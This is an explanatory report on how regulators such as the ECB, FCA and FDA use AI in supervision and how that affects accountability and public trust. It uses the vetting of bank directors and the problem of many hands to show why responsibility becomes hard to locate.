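# Public trust and regulator accountability when AI is used in supervision

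## What supervision is and how regulators are held to account

Supervision is the continuing work of checking that firms or products meet the rules, and stepping in when they do not. Regulators are the public bodies that do this work, and they oversee banks, securities markets, medicines, aircraft and railways. Their staff, known as supervisors, read what firms send them, question managers, inspect premises and decide where to look next. Much of this work involves documents, and regulators have begun to give part of it to artificial intelligence (AI). A language model, which is software trained on very large amounts of text to produce text on request, can summarise a filing or draft a finding. An AI agent carries out a series of steps towards a goal, such as fetching records and sending queries, without a person approving each step. Firms and people affected by a decision will still want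 to know who made it and why. Whether anyone at the regulator can tell them depends largely on arrangements made long before regulators began using AI.

### Supervision, rule-writing and punishment

Supervision is the work a regulator does between the writing of rules, mostly by legislatures, and the punishment of those who break them. For example, the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area since November 2014, which includes vetting the people who join their boards. In its *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021), the ECB states that the guide adds no new rules and describes the vetting as preventive and distinct from criminal or administrative infringement procedures. The vetting is meant to keep unsuitable people off boards, so a candidate can fail for lack of time or experience without having done anything wrong.

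Punishment is a small part of supervisory work by number of cases. In its annual report on supervision in 2025, the ECB counted 1,672 individual vetting procedures and 16 enforcement and sanctioning proceedings. It publishes the penalties, but it explains in *What is fit and proper supervision?* (2016) that it does not publish its decisions on directors. As a result, almost nobody sees most of these decisions except the people they affect.

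The line between supervision and rule-writing is less clear. The ECB notes in the foreword to its *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision Volume III* (2026) that, as a supervisor, it also adopts some legal acts of general application. It has also issued many guides and letters setting out what it expects of banks, and a bank that receives a written expectation from its supervisor has good reason to treat it much like a rule. PwC Legal's *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* reports that in June 2026 the ECB announced it had reviewed about 130 such publications, would discontinue around 40, and would label the legal status of the different kinds more clearly.

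### What it means to be accountable

People use "accountability" to mean almost anything good in government. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) proposes a narrower meaning that can be checked against the facts. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or a whole agency. The forum is whoever the account is owed to, such as a superior, a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist.

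Under this definition, a press release is not an account, because nobody can question it. Publishing data helps a forum do its work, but transparency alone does not oblige any particular body to examine the data. Consulting the industry before a decision does not count either, because an account is given after the fact.

Scholars disagree about the last part, whether the actor must face possible consequences. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require possible consequences, and argues that they separate being held to account from a "non-committal provision of information". He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman in many countries cannot punish anyone and yet often secures redress. A ruined public reputation also counts. The disagreement matters for regulators because a parliamentary committee can often question the head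 of a regulator but cannot overturn a decision about one firm. The hearing itself is accountability on the looser view, while for Bovens it depends on what could follow, such as bad publicity, a change in the law or the end of a career.

Three neighbouring ideas are easy to run together here:

- **Answerability** is the duty to respond when a forum asks. The head of an agency can owe answers for work that somebody else did.
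- **Moral responsibility** depends on what a person actually contributed. Bovens uses the fraud scandal at Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, to show the difference: a director who ordered secret accounts, a finance head who condoned them and a statistician who merely processed data do not deserve the same blame.
- **Legal liability** is exposure to a court's orders or penalties, and it often falls on the organisation. Even that has limits. When Bovens wrote, most European countries gave public bodies immunity from criminal liability.

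Accountability, blame and liability often do not fall on the same person. The chair of a regulator may have to defend before parliament a refusal that a junior supervisor drafted, yet deserve little of the blame for its errors and face no personal liability.

### Independence and discretion

In a parliamentary democracy, voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate to ministers, who delegate to civil servants. Bovens describes political accountability as the same chain in reverse, with each group answering to the one that delegated power to it. Lawmakers deliberately weaken this chain when they make a regulator independent, because they do not want a minister to be able to order leniency for a favoured bank. The drawback is that nobody elects the supervisors and no minister can tell them how to decide a case.

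Supervisors nonetheless have wide discretion. Tests such as "good repute" or "sufficient experience" require interpretation, and two careful supervisors could disagree about the same candidate. Elisa Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, argues that central banks owe citizens and elected representatives an explanation of monetary policy because independence gives them considerable discretion over decisions with wide effects. The ECB describes accountability as the necessary counterpart of its independence. The same reasoning applies to supervision, if anything more strongly, because a supervisory decision can end an identifiable person's appointment.

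Bovens's distinction between accountability and control partly answers the concern that close scrutiny could lead to political control. A minister who gives orders in advance controls the regulator, whereas a forum that demands reasons afterwards leaves the decision with the body the law assigned it to, although a supervisor who expects hard questions will probably decide with them in mind. The ECB's arrangements follow this pattern. Its *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision Volume II* (2026) includes a 2013 agreement with the European Parliament on democratic oversight and a 2019 memorandum with the European Court of Auditors on audits of its supervision. Parliament passes a resolution on banking supervision and the ECB responds in writing, as in its *Feedback on the European Parliament’s resolution on Banking Union*, which addresses comments Parliament adopted in April 2026.

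Courts, auditors and parliaments judge regulators by different standards, and Bovens calls the resulting burden the problem of many eyes. A court asks whether a decision was lawful, while an auditor may care more about whether the process was efficient, so a decision can satisfy one and not the other.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Depositors cannot inspect a bank's loan book, patients cannot rerun the trials behind a medicine, and passengers cannot check an aircraft's maintenance. They rely on regulators to make these checks for them. Depositors who lose confidence may withdraw their money all at once and bring down a sound bank. In *More effective fit and proper decisions* (2022), the ECB gives public trust as one of its reasons for vetting directors.

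Trust in this sense is an attitude people have towards the regulator. Trustworthiness is whether the regulator deserves it, and either can exist without the other. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *Trust Trustworthiness Transparency*, argues that it would be "foolish to aim simply for 'more trust'" in institutions. Savers who trust a regulator that does its job badly may leave their money in failing banks. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill rejects the aim of rebuilding trust as misconceived. Her advice is to be trustworthy first and then to give other people good evidence of it. TigTech's *Trust and Tech Governance* applies this advice to the regulation of technology.

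That second step is hard for a supervisor because much of the evidence is confidential and most of the public could not assess it anyway. But people can observe whether somebody with access to the file, such as a court or an auditor, can examine the regulator's work and sometimes finds against it. This accountability is therefore a large part of the evidence on which an outsider could reasonably base trust.

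### Vetting a bank director

The vetting of bank directors shows where these duties fall on particular people. Suppose a large euro-area bank proposes a new board member. EU law sets five criteria: experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and independence of mind, time commitment, and the suitability of the board as a whole. The bank first makes its own assessment and sends the candidate's file to the national supervisor. Staff there read it with two groups at the ECB: the Authorisation Division and the joint supervisory team that follows this bank day to day. The three reach a joint assessment, which is in effect the recommendation.

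Supervisors may also interview the candidate. The ECB's guide requires an interview for a new chief executive or chair at a stand-alone bank or the top bank of a group, with narrow exceptions, and makes it optional for other appointments. If concerns remain, a second interview can cover the specific facts behind them. The ECB should in principle record the second interview and send the record to the candidate for agreement.

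*Decision (EU) 2017/935 of the European Central Bank* (2016) lets designated heads of work units jointly approve a candidate for bank director in straightforward cases, but not refuse one. They also may not decide on directors of a group's top bank, on anyone facing criminal proceedings or a regulatory investigation, or on cases that are too complex or lack enough information. Refusals and these other cases go to the ECB's Supervisory Board, which approves a draft decision, and then to the Governing Council, which adopts the draft by not objecting. When the Governing Council uses its written procedure, members have at most five working days to consider a supervisory decision.

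There is a good reason to send the most serious decisions to the highest level. But it means that an easy approval is made in the names of a few managers fairly close to the file, while a refusal comes from two committees whose members may never have met the candidate. No single official is accountable for the refusal; the ECB answers for it as an institution, which Bovens calls corporate accountability.

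Before the ECB refuses a candidate, the bank and, where relevant, the candidate have at least two weeks to respond, usually in writing. The ECB must then give reasons for its decision. Azzutti and Magalhães Batista argue in *Challenges for AI-Enhanced Banking Supervision* that reasons make it possible to understand, contest and review a decision. A candidate who still objects can go to the Administrative Board of Review, a panel of outside experts. The board gives an opinion within two months, which the ECB must consider but need not follow. The candidate can then go to the EU courts.

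Few supervisory decisions are challenged before the ECB's review panel. In *Administrative Board of Review* (2024), the ECB reports that the panel completed 36 opinions in its first ten years, covering supervisory decisions of every kind. The panel proposed keeping the decision unchanged in 17 cases, amending it or improving its reasoning in ten, and scrapping it in two. It found the other seven requests inadmissible. By comparison, the ECB took roughly 2,500 individual supervisory decisions in 2025 alone. The low number of challenges could mean that the decisions are good or that banks are reluctant to fight a supervisor they deal with regularly, and we cannot tell which from these figures.

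Many difficult cases also end before there is anything to appeal. In 2025, the ECB had concerns about at least one criterion in about 41% of its assessments. Only about 9% of its decisions carried formal requirements, so it resolved many of these concerns without them. When concerns were serious enough to make a refusal likely, banks tended to withdraw the candidate, which happened 30 times that year. A withdrawal leaves no decision, so no panel or court reviews the supervisors' reasoning.

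An Irish case shows what an appeals body can do when a refusal reaches it. The Central Bank of Ireland, which vets candidates for senior roles in finance, rejected a funds executive proposed for a fund's board. In February 2024 the Irish Financial Services Appeals Tribunal found that the central bank had denied the applicant fair procedure at each stage. It held the decision legally "incorrect" and sent the application back, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons in *Tribunal rejects Central Bank’s handling of PCF approval application* (2024). Many of the problems arose in the interview. Fieldfisher's *Independent review of the Central Bank’s fitness* reports that the questioning resembled an investigation, the applicant could not take notes, there was no stenographer, and the minutes did not accurately reflect the conversation.

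The official who made the final decision had taken no earlier part in the case. This is normally a safeguard, because a fresh reader has no position to defend, but here it left the official dependent on what others had written. The Irish Times' *Spotlight on Central Bank’s vetting process should lower risk of groupthink* (2024) calls the heavy reliance on the interview the most egregious failing. The process involved no AI. An identifiable person had the power to decide and used it, but gave the record too much weight.

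The tribunal could not say whether the refusal had been the right outcome, The Irish Times reported in *Central Bank to review fitness and probity process after flawed decision* (2024). The central bank still had to reassess the application, and its governor, Gabriel Makhlouf, commissioned a review from Andrea Enria, who had recently stepped down as the ECB's chief banking supervisor. Enria made twelve recommendations. The central bank's *Fitness and Probity Review Report on Implementation of Recommendations* (2025) lists greater seniority in decision-making among the critical areas for improvement. By June 2026 the bank had confirmed that all twelve recommendations were in place, according to William Fry's *Fitness & Probity Review*.

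## How regulators use AI today

The ECB already uses AI to help vet bank directors. *Artificial intelligence and supervision* (Machado, 2025), a speech by a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, describes a tool called Heimdall that reads the questionnaires banks submit, translates them where needed and highlights passages for review by supervisors, who still make the assessment. Other regulators have tools that rank insurance products by complexity or help draft inspection reports, and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is exploring AI agents that would respond first to signs of market abuse.

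These uses differ in how close they come to the decision. From furthest to closest, they are tools that find documents, tools that summarise them, tools that flag or rank firms for attention, tools that recommend or draft a conclusion, and agents that act. The order matters for accountability because tools closer to the decision tend to be harder to check. A supervisor can check a search result by opening the document, but checking a ranking of two hundred firms means redoing much of the analysis. One product often covers several of these uses, so its name is a poor guide to how much it influences a particular case.

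### Finding documents

The ECB's Athena tool searches millions of pages in response to a supervisor's question. It returns relevant guidance or information about a bank, gives a summary of the key points and shows its sources. Medusa similarly searches findings (the problems supervisors identify at a bank) and measures (the steps they require it to take), and also produces charts and statistical analyses. With both tools, the supervisor chooses what to look for and interprets the results.

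Many other authorities are building search tools. Prenio (2025) surveyed 42 financial authorities for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. The resulting paper, *Starting with the basics*, describes several authorities that were developing chatbots to answer questions about their own rules. These chatbots generally use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches the authority's documents for passages that match the question and a language model writes an answer from them. This lowers the risk of hallucination, where a model produces a plausible but false statement. If the answer cites its sources, the supervisor can also check it against them.

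Citations don't catch every error, though. Björn Fastabend heads the unit at BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, that processes filings in XBRL, a format in which each figure carries a machine-readable tag. He built a test tool that let a language model query US companies' filings. XBRL International's *The Known Unknown* (2026) reports that he asked it the same question five times and got five different answers. The US tagging scheme has 80 concepts related to revenue, and the model picked a different one each time, without inventing any figures. Each answer could have cited a real figure from a filing, so a supervisor who asked only once would have had little reason to doubt it.

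### Summarising files

Regulators' use of AI has spread furthest in summarising documents. Most of the generative AI tools (those that produce text or other content, including language models) that Prenio found in use in early 2025 did basic document work, such as summarising, translating or extracting key facts from news articles and firms' submissions. Staff widely used publicly available products for this, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek and Perplexity. Authorities worried about staff entering confidential data into third-party software, which is a serious concern when the data is a bank's inspection file.

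Heimdall, which translates a bank's questionnaire and highlights passages in it, belongs here too. Machado stresses that "Heimdall does not decide", and formally this is right, since the staff who read the file still reach a joint assessment and the ECB's decision-makers still adopt or reject it. But highlighting steers attention, so if a candidate mentions an old regulatory investigation in a passage that Heimdall leaves unmarked, a busy supervisor may overlook it. Machado gives no figure for how often this happens. The Irish tribunal case showed how a decision-maker can go wrong by relying on an incomplete record written by other people, and a summary is the same kind of record.

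Summarising can be hard to separate from judging. Prenio describes an authority that is developing a tool to analyse the minutes of bank board meetings. The tool produces a map of the topics, a measure of how far each director dominated the discussion and an assessment of the bank's reputational risk. A supervisor could check the topics against the minutes in an hour, but the risk assessment is an opinion about the bank, based on what is usually an edited account of the meeting.

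### Flagging and ranking firms

Supervisors cannot examine every firm closely, so they spend more time where they expect more harm, and AI increasingly helps them decide where that is. The ECB's Delphi combines market indicators with information from social media and shows the emerging risks for each bank on a dashboard for supervisors to interpret. *Closing the gap*, by Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, describes Veridic, a tool at the French banking and insurance supervisor ACPR. Veridic extracts the characteristics of life insurance products from the information sheets that insurers must provide and ranks the products by complexity. Italy's securities regulator, CONSOB, has worked with the University of Trento on a tool that looks for misleading environmental claims in green bond documents. The tool cut the time for an analysis from four hours to ten minutes.

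Some of these tools come close to judging a firm. Payment companies in one jurisdiction send their supervisor long assurance reports from their auditors every year, in formats ranging from scanned pages to slides. Prenio describes an application that converts the reports into text, summarises them by topic and sorts them by how well the company complies with the rules. Supervisors use the results to identify which companies to examine next and which should face enforcement action. They still have to open the examination or enforcement case themselves, but a company in the tool's lowest category enters that process with a poor rating.

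It is harder to hold a regulator accountable when a ranking tool wrongly passes over a firm than when it wrongly flags one. If the tool wrongly flags a firm, a supervisor wastes some time looking into it and finds nothing, and the firm will probably complain. If the tool wrongly passes over a firm, nobody writes a decision not to look, so there is nothing to appeal, and the mistake may come to light only when the firm fails.

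Fastabend wants to apply this sort of analysis to every filing. At present a supervisor usually has to open a tool and ask it a question. Under his proposal, which XBRL International's *AI on autopilot?* summarised in October 2026, AI would run inside the system that processes incoming reports. It would compare new filings with those of similar banks and flag the unusual ones before a supervisor looked at them. Statistical software would pick out what is unusual, and a language model would use the definitions behind the tags to explain why it might matter. A second "fact-check AI" could catch false alarms. Supervisors would verify findings with conventional data-analysis software, and any finding that led to regulatory action would need a full audit trail so that others could reconstruct how it was reached.

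This is one official's proposal. In *From Data to Insights*, an earlier article in the same series, Fastabend (2025) states that the views are his own and not BaFin's. He has also been cautious about what AI should do. XBRL International's *Steps to a new reality* summarizes his view of AI as "good at spotting patterns, terrible at taking responsibility".

One advantage of the design is that every bank would get the same first look, which today depends on which supervisor has the file and how willing they are to use new software. XBRL International notes as a side benefit that supervisors who avoid such tools would get the results anyway. But they could then no longer choose to form a view of a filing before seeing the system's results. The fact-check would help with false alarms, but it can't find missed problems because it only checks what the first system flags. To catch those, a regulator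 would probably need people to read a random sample of unflagged filings.

### Recommending and drafting

By early 2025, regulators were already using AI to help draft inspection reports, messages to firms and documents that set out supervisory decisions, according to Prenio's survey. The supervisor gives the tool material and instructions, then edits the draft. A court or review panel later examines the reasons for a decision. If the model supplied some of those reasons, the official who signs has to be able to defend them as their own.

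Other tools make recommendations to supervisors. Large banks must keep recovery plans that explain how they would restore their finances after a severe shock. One authority in Prenio's survey is developing an application that checks whether a plan contains the required elements, classifies them against set criteria, gives a rationale for each finding and lists the points that need a closer look. Supervisors use this output to make the final evaluation. For now, a central team runs the application and sends them the output as a spreadsheet. Fernández and colleagues interviewed a central bank whose internal agent goes a little further, identifying the high-risk areas of a supervised firm and suggesting next steps to human analysts. The central bank reported that the agent cut the review time from a week to less than a day and could raise issues that a manual check might miss, but *Closing the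 gap* gives no error rate.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further than most financial supervisors in giving AI to its staff. Much of its work, unlike theirs, is deciding whether a medicine may be sold, although it also inspects factories and monitors products on the market. In June 2025, the FDA launched Elsa, a language-model tool. AJMC, a US health-care journal, reported that staff were already using it to speed up reviews of clinical trial protocols and to identify high-priority targets for inspection. Some reviewers found that Elsa invented studies.

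In December 2025 the FDA added AI agents for longer tasks, including pre-market reviews, checks on reviews, inspections and product monitoring after approval. It reported that more than 70% of staff used Elsa voluntarily. The agency called the agents "entirely optional", according to BioSpace's *FDA Rolls Out Agentic Models in Bid to ‘Modernize’ Regulatory Workflows*.

Until May 2026, reviewers had to upload documents to Elsa for each conversation. That month the FDA released Elsa 4.0 with HALO, a platform that merges more than 40 of the agency's data systems, so staff can now query the agency's records directly. Sidley's *FDA’s Elsa at Eleven Months* quotes the agency's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, as saying, "Now, Elsa sits on top of our data." Staff can also use Elsa to generate documents, analyse figures and run custom agents, according to MeriTalk's *FDA rolls out latest version of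 Elsa AI and a data platform*. The change saves time, but reviewers may no longer know which documents the model has used, as they did when they uploaded the files themselves.

FDA officials describe their approach as "human in the lead". They said AI makes no regulatory decisions today and that inspectors cannot yet rely on it in real time during a visit, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*. They did not rule out AI making such decisions in the future.

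By late 2026, most of the people behind the FDA's AI tools had left. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported in July that Commissioner Marty Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer had all gone. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI remained a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, an AI and regulatory strategy executive, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who now led and governed the agency-wide work. Anyone who asks the FDA why it designed Elsa as it did will now mostly be asking officials who did not make those choices. The agency's publications have also become slightly harder to search for an answer because its term for AI is changing. RAPS's *FDA to refer to AI as ‘super intelligence’ going forward* reported in November that the FDA would use "super intelligence" in all official documents, and the FDA (2026) says on its website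 that an executive order requires the change across federal agencies.

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Gemini, Google's language model, to draft regulations. A flawed rule could affect far more people than a flawed supervisory letter to one bank. But US agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and invite comments before it takes effect, which gives outsiders a chance to find the flaws, whereas a supervisory letter normally goes to one firm in confidence. AI-drafted rules also raise legal objections, mainly about whether the agency has done its own reasoning.

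### Acting

The FCA is exploring whether AI agents could act first when something looks wrong in wholesale markets, where banks and investment firms trade with each other. In a June 2026 speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, spoke of agentic AI as a "first responder" in monitoring these markets. The FCA would combine large datasets, at a billion rows a day, with supervisory judgement to tackle market abuse faster (Rathi, 2026). The speech does not specify what an agent could do before a person looked at the case. An agent might gather the trades around a suspicious price movement and pass them to an investigator. It might also close alerts that appear harmless, which would be a much bigger step because closing an alert can end the matter.

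Resch writes in *Financial regulators need to build ethics into their AI systems* that the FCA "employs agentic AI for market abuse detection". But Rathi, who runs the FCA, said it was "exploring" this, so it is safer to treat the first responder as a plan.

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), commissioned by the FCA's board, proposes a limit on how independently such agents should act. It describes five roles a person can have as AI takes on more of the work. An operator uses AI as a tool, and a collaborator plans and acts with it. A consultant receives options and recommendations from AI and then decides. An approver authorises actions that AI has prepared, and an observer watches the results while AI acts continuously within agreed limits. The review recommends that the FCA develop AI for its own work up to the consultant and approver levels but not the observer level. An agent could then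 sort firms' submissions, test the evidence in them, keep a log of issues and prepare a request for information, which a supervisor would approve before it went out.

The Mills review keeps human supervisors responsible for "engagement with firms (outside agent-to-agent communication)", and that exception may prove important. The review envisages FCA agents exchanging information with firms' agents, and leaves open whether this should happen widely or case by case. It also calls for identity, permission and audit arrangements for the agents. Even so, a firm has to answer a regulator's request for information, and the answer can start an investigation. If agents send some of these requests to each other, the approver level no longer describes everything the FCA's AI does.

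The FCA's board and executives have yet to decide whether to adopt the recommendation. Fernández and colleagues found nothing more autonomous at other financial supervisors. Those that had agents mostly used them as assistants for low-risk internal work or as reviewers that guide inspectors. It is a separate question whether a person's approval is much of a check on an agent that prepares hundreds of actions a day.

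### Why regulators are adopting AI

The first reason regulators usually give for using AI is the volume of material. The FCA's billion rows of data a day are far more than people could read, and inspectors at a bank have more documents than they can read during a visit. Most of the authorities in Prenio's survey named faster access to information as the benefit of generative AI. Some also expected more accurate information, which Prenio found surprising given how often the models hallucinate. Machado instead argues that the main gain at the ECB is quality, because supervisors can draw on more sources and treat similar banks more consistently. Machado's speech includes no measurements of this.

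Regulators also turn to AI because they are short of staff. The supervisors whom Fernández and colleagues interviewed wanted AI to handle low-risk work so that staff could concentrate on riskier firms. But staff shortages also slow adoption. Authorities in both *Closing the gap* and Prenio's survey named a lack of technical skills among their main obstacles, and regulators often struggle most to hire people who can build and test these systems. A regulator that adopts AI to make up for a staff shortage may therefore lack people to check the results.

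Regulators also point to the use of AI by the firms they supervise. In figures collected by Fernández and colleagues, about 30% of financial institutions claimed to have fully deployed generative AI. Rathi (2026), in *Renaissance at market speed*, told trading firms that at market speed "you can't have a human approving every decision". Supervisors who work from quarterly returns will struggle to follow such markets. An April 2026 report, covered in The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*, concludes that regulators must adopt AI agents themselves to match the systems they oversee.

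Banks increasingly use AI to draft what they send to the ECB, and supervisors increasingly use AI to review it. Machado warns that AI could end up assessing AI while the real risks stay hidden. The ECB's countermeasures are to sample the raw data, compare what a bank says with independent indicators and question anything that looks too neat. These checks take supervisors' time, so they will use up some of the time that AI saves.

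### How many regulators use it

Estimates of adoption vary enormously, mainly because the surveys count different things. Prenio asked about generative AI in supervision, while the trade publication Central Banking asks a small group of supervisors each year about AI of any kind. Its *Supervisors widely use suptech tools for data collection and validation* gives results for 2025, when AI was much less common than suptech in general (technology that supervisors use in their own work, with or without AI). Its *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) gives results for the following year. Fernández and colleagues use results from the *State of SupTech Report 2025*, by the Cambridge SupTech Lab and Digital Transformation Solutions, which has the largest of these samples.

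| Survey | Authorities | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prenio, January to March 2025 | 42 | 12 using generative AI in supervision, 20 more developing or experimenting with it |
| Central Banking, 2025 benchmark | 33 | 24.2% using AI |
| Fernández and colleagues, from the *State of SupTech Report 2025* | 148 | Generative AI: 2% in sustained use, 16% in limited use, 16% running pilots, 30% exploring, 36% "not applicable" |
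| Central Banking, 2026 benchmark | 35 | 74.3% using AI |

The large jump in Central Banking's figures rests on few institutions. The percentages correspond to about eight authorities in 2025 and 26 in 2026, and the two groups may not have the same members. An authority where a few people summarise documents with a chatbot could also count as a user. Prenio's respondents belong to a network for authorities interested in suptech, so they are probably ahead of other authorities in using AI.

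The *State of SupTech* figures suggest slower change. Cambridge SupTech Lab's *State of SupTech Report 2024* (2024) found that reported use of generative AI rose from 8% of agencies in 2023 to 19% in 2024. In the 2025 edition, limited and sustained use total 18%. The categories may have changed between editions, so the figures do not prove that adoption stalled, but they show no sign of a boom by late 2025.

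Agents may be spreading faster. Fernández and colleagues cite a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance study in which about 28% of supervisors reported at least piloting them. The study sampled 130 central banks and financial authorities, according to Kitco's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026). That share is hard to reconcile with the handful of authorities that Fernández and colleagues describe as testing agents, unless many of the 28% are running only small pilots.

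The number of regulators that depend on AI to do their work may be the most useful figure for accountability. In early 2025, most of the authorities in Prenio's survey that already used generative AI let supervisors decide whether to use it, and only one had a tool that staff needed to complete a supervisory process. A system like Fastabend's would make staff depend on AI for every filing a regulator receives.

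### Regulators' rules for their own AI

Some regulators have set conditions on their own use of AI. Each use at the ECB must pass an internal assessment of operational risk before staff can build even a prototype, and the FCA requires an independent ethics evaluation before deployment. The *State of SupTech Report 2025* suggests that such arrangements are uncommon. Resch reports these figures from it:

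- 37% of authorities had no formal governance or ethical framework for AI in supervision.
- 3% had developed their own framework specifically for suptech.
- 6% conducted regular ethical audits.
- 5% published transparency reports on how AI affects their supervisory decisions.
- 12% required developers and users to train in ethical AI principles.

Resch concludes that most authorities lack basic accountability frameworks while more than 60% are pursuing AI. The finding that 37% have no framework is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In the same survey, 67% of authorities were using, piloting or exploring AI, so about a third were doing none of these and had little need for a framework. If both percentages cover the same respondents, between 4% and 37% of authorities were pursuing AI without any framework.

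The low figures for audits, reports and training are more reliable. Even if every authority that conducts ethical audits is among the 67%, only about 9% of that group conducts them. By the same calculation, at most about 7% publish transparency reports and 18% require training. Many in the group were only exploring AI and may add these measures before they deploy it. But only 8.8% of authorities named ethical concerns or unintended effects on society as a barrier to deployment, and 8.1% named bias or discrimination. Resch suggests that authorities may report few such risks because they rarely check for them.

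## How responsibility becomes hard to locate

When AI prepares a candidate's file at the ECB, the same people still make the decision under the rules. But they may be less able to explain it, and others who could explain parts of it may have no duty to do so. Scholars have described several ways this can happen, but most were writing about interest rates, oil spills, lifts and nuclear power plants rather than regulators. Applying their work to regulators that use AI therefore rests mostly on argument, with little direct observation.

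A hypothetical case helps to test the arguments. A banking group proposes a new director for one of its smaller subsidiaries. Three years ago a foreign securities regulator investigated the candidate, who discloses this in an annex to the questionnaire. Heimdall, the ECB's tool for translating and highlighting questionnaires, does not highlight the annex. Nobody notices the disclosure, two managers approve the candidate, and a year later a newspaper reports the investigation.

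### Influence before the decision

The officials who approved this candidate are easy to identify. An early version of the ECB's signing rules, *Delegated fit and proper decisions*, required two senior officials to adopt each routine approval together. One was the deputy director general in charge of fit and proper decisions, or the head of the Authorisation Division as a stand-in. The other came from the department that supervised the bank. But neither official chose which passages the staff would read closely.

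Mustacchi distinguishes formal responsibility, which can stay clear, from substantive responsibility, which becomes harder to identify as AI output passes between technical teams and policymakers. A model that influences which risks a central bank considers relevant also influences the reasoning that follows. She is therefore little reassured by the label "decision support", which means AI output that informs a decision formally taken by a person.

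Mustacchi writes about monetary policy and gives no cases. The problem is more concrete in vetting because, under the rules, the contents of the file partly determine who decides. Managers normally may not approve a candidate whom a regulator has investigated, but *Decision (EU) 2021/1438 of the European Central Bank* (2021) makes an exception if an assessment finds that the matter does not affect the candidate's reputation. The assessment covers the seriousness of the accusation and whether at least five years have passed since any sanction. The annex should have prompted this assessment, and the file might well have gone to the Supervisory Board. Since nobody noticed the annex, the file stayed with two managers who, on a plain reading of the rule, may have had no power to approve it.

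Reappointments are even more exposed to this kind of mistake. Managers decide them, even at a group's top bank, if the ECB did not object last time and there have been no material new facts since. In practice, a new fact can change who decides only if somebody notices it.

Officials have always depended on what other people put in front of them, as did the Irish official who refused the funds executive. If a junior supervisor prepared the material, a manager can ask afterwards why the annex seemed unimportant. A language model will also answer that question, often fluently, but Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that such explanations may not reflect the real basis of the output. Software errors also tend to repeat, so a tool that handles annexes badly affects candidates at every bank, whereas a tired supervisor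 who skips an annex affects one candidate.

Something similar nearly happened outside regulation. A participant in *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of the UK public sector, described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary "called out something completely different", and the social worker caught the error by reading the summary. A careful reader can question a false statement on the page, but the missing highlight in the vetting case is harder to catch because the supervisor would have to read the whole questionnaire to notice it.

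Mustacchi argues that institutions should establish accountability by tracing AI's influence back through the analysis. The institution should be able to reconstruct what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they found, whether anyone questioned or overrode it, and who took responsibility for using it. In the case of the missing annex, even a complete record of Heimdall's highlights would help only if somebody compared it with the original questionnaire.

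### Many hands

The American political theorist Dennis Thompson first analysed the "problem of many hands" in 1980. Many people contribute to what a large organisation does, so it is difficult even in principle to say who is responsible for the result (Thompson, 2014, *Responsibility for Failures of Government*).

Many people and organisations handle a vetting file. The ECB's *Fit and Proper Procedures* (2024), a data protection record, lists the fit and proper division, the joint supervisory teams, a secretariat, editors, translators and the national authorities. For Heimdall, it adds IBM's German subsidiary and Amazon's cloud service, which process the data on the ECB's behalf. Some of the information comes from outside these bodies, including from the media, credit registers and commercial databases. The record covers who handles personal data, so it does not identify who decided what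 Heimdall should highlight.

After the newspaper story, each of these people could give a true but incomplete account. The bank submitted the annex. The software supplier built what the ECB had specified, and the ECB's developers tested the tool on ordinary questionnaires. The national supervisor expected the ECB's tool to pick up anything unusual in translation. The joint supervisory team read the highlighted passages, and the two managers relied on a joint assessment that raised no concerns. A parliamentary committee could question all of them without finding anyone able to account for the approval as a whole.

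Braham and van Hees distinguish responsibility voids from fragmented responsibility. In a void, people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is fragmented, at least some of them are responsible, but for different features of the outcome. The vetting case looks more like fragmentation, because the developers could answer for their tests and the supervisors for how they read the file. That is unsatisfying, but it gives an investigator somewhere to start.

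Thompson thinks investigators usually stop looking for responsible individuals too early. In his view, people are responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act under compulsion or in excusable ignorance. These people are easier to identify when the outcome is described narrowly. "The ECB approved an unsuitable director" has dozens of contributors, but "nobody tested whether Heimdall picks up investigations disclosed in annexes" probably has two or three. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done the same, because everyone in the chain could use it, and then nobody would be responsible.

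Holding only the institution responsible also has a drawback. It treats all members as equally to blame or equally excused, whatever they did. Thompson observes that leaders who announce that they take full responsibility typically suffer few consequences, and that the announcement often cuts short the search for who was responsible. The same risk arises when the ECB defends a refusal or an approval as an institution.

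There is good evidence that responsibility becomes hard to locate when many people or agencies share regulatory work, but not yet that AI causes this. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, several US agencies shared oversight of offshore drilling and none had overall authority. The main agency also had to promote the industry, which conflicted with its oversight role. Dissenting members of the commission that investigated the 2007 financial crisis complained, "When everything is important, nothing is," because the majority had named so many culprits.

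When a regulator uses AI, more people contribute to its decisions, and some of them work outside the regulator or have moved on, as most of the people behind the FDA's tools have. Thompson would appoint specific people to monitor how the organisation works and hold them accountable if they ignore a known defect. He admits this adds still more people, though with more precisely defined duties.

### Outputs that nobody foresaw

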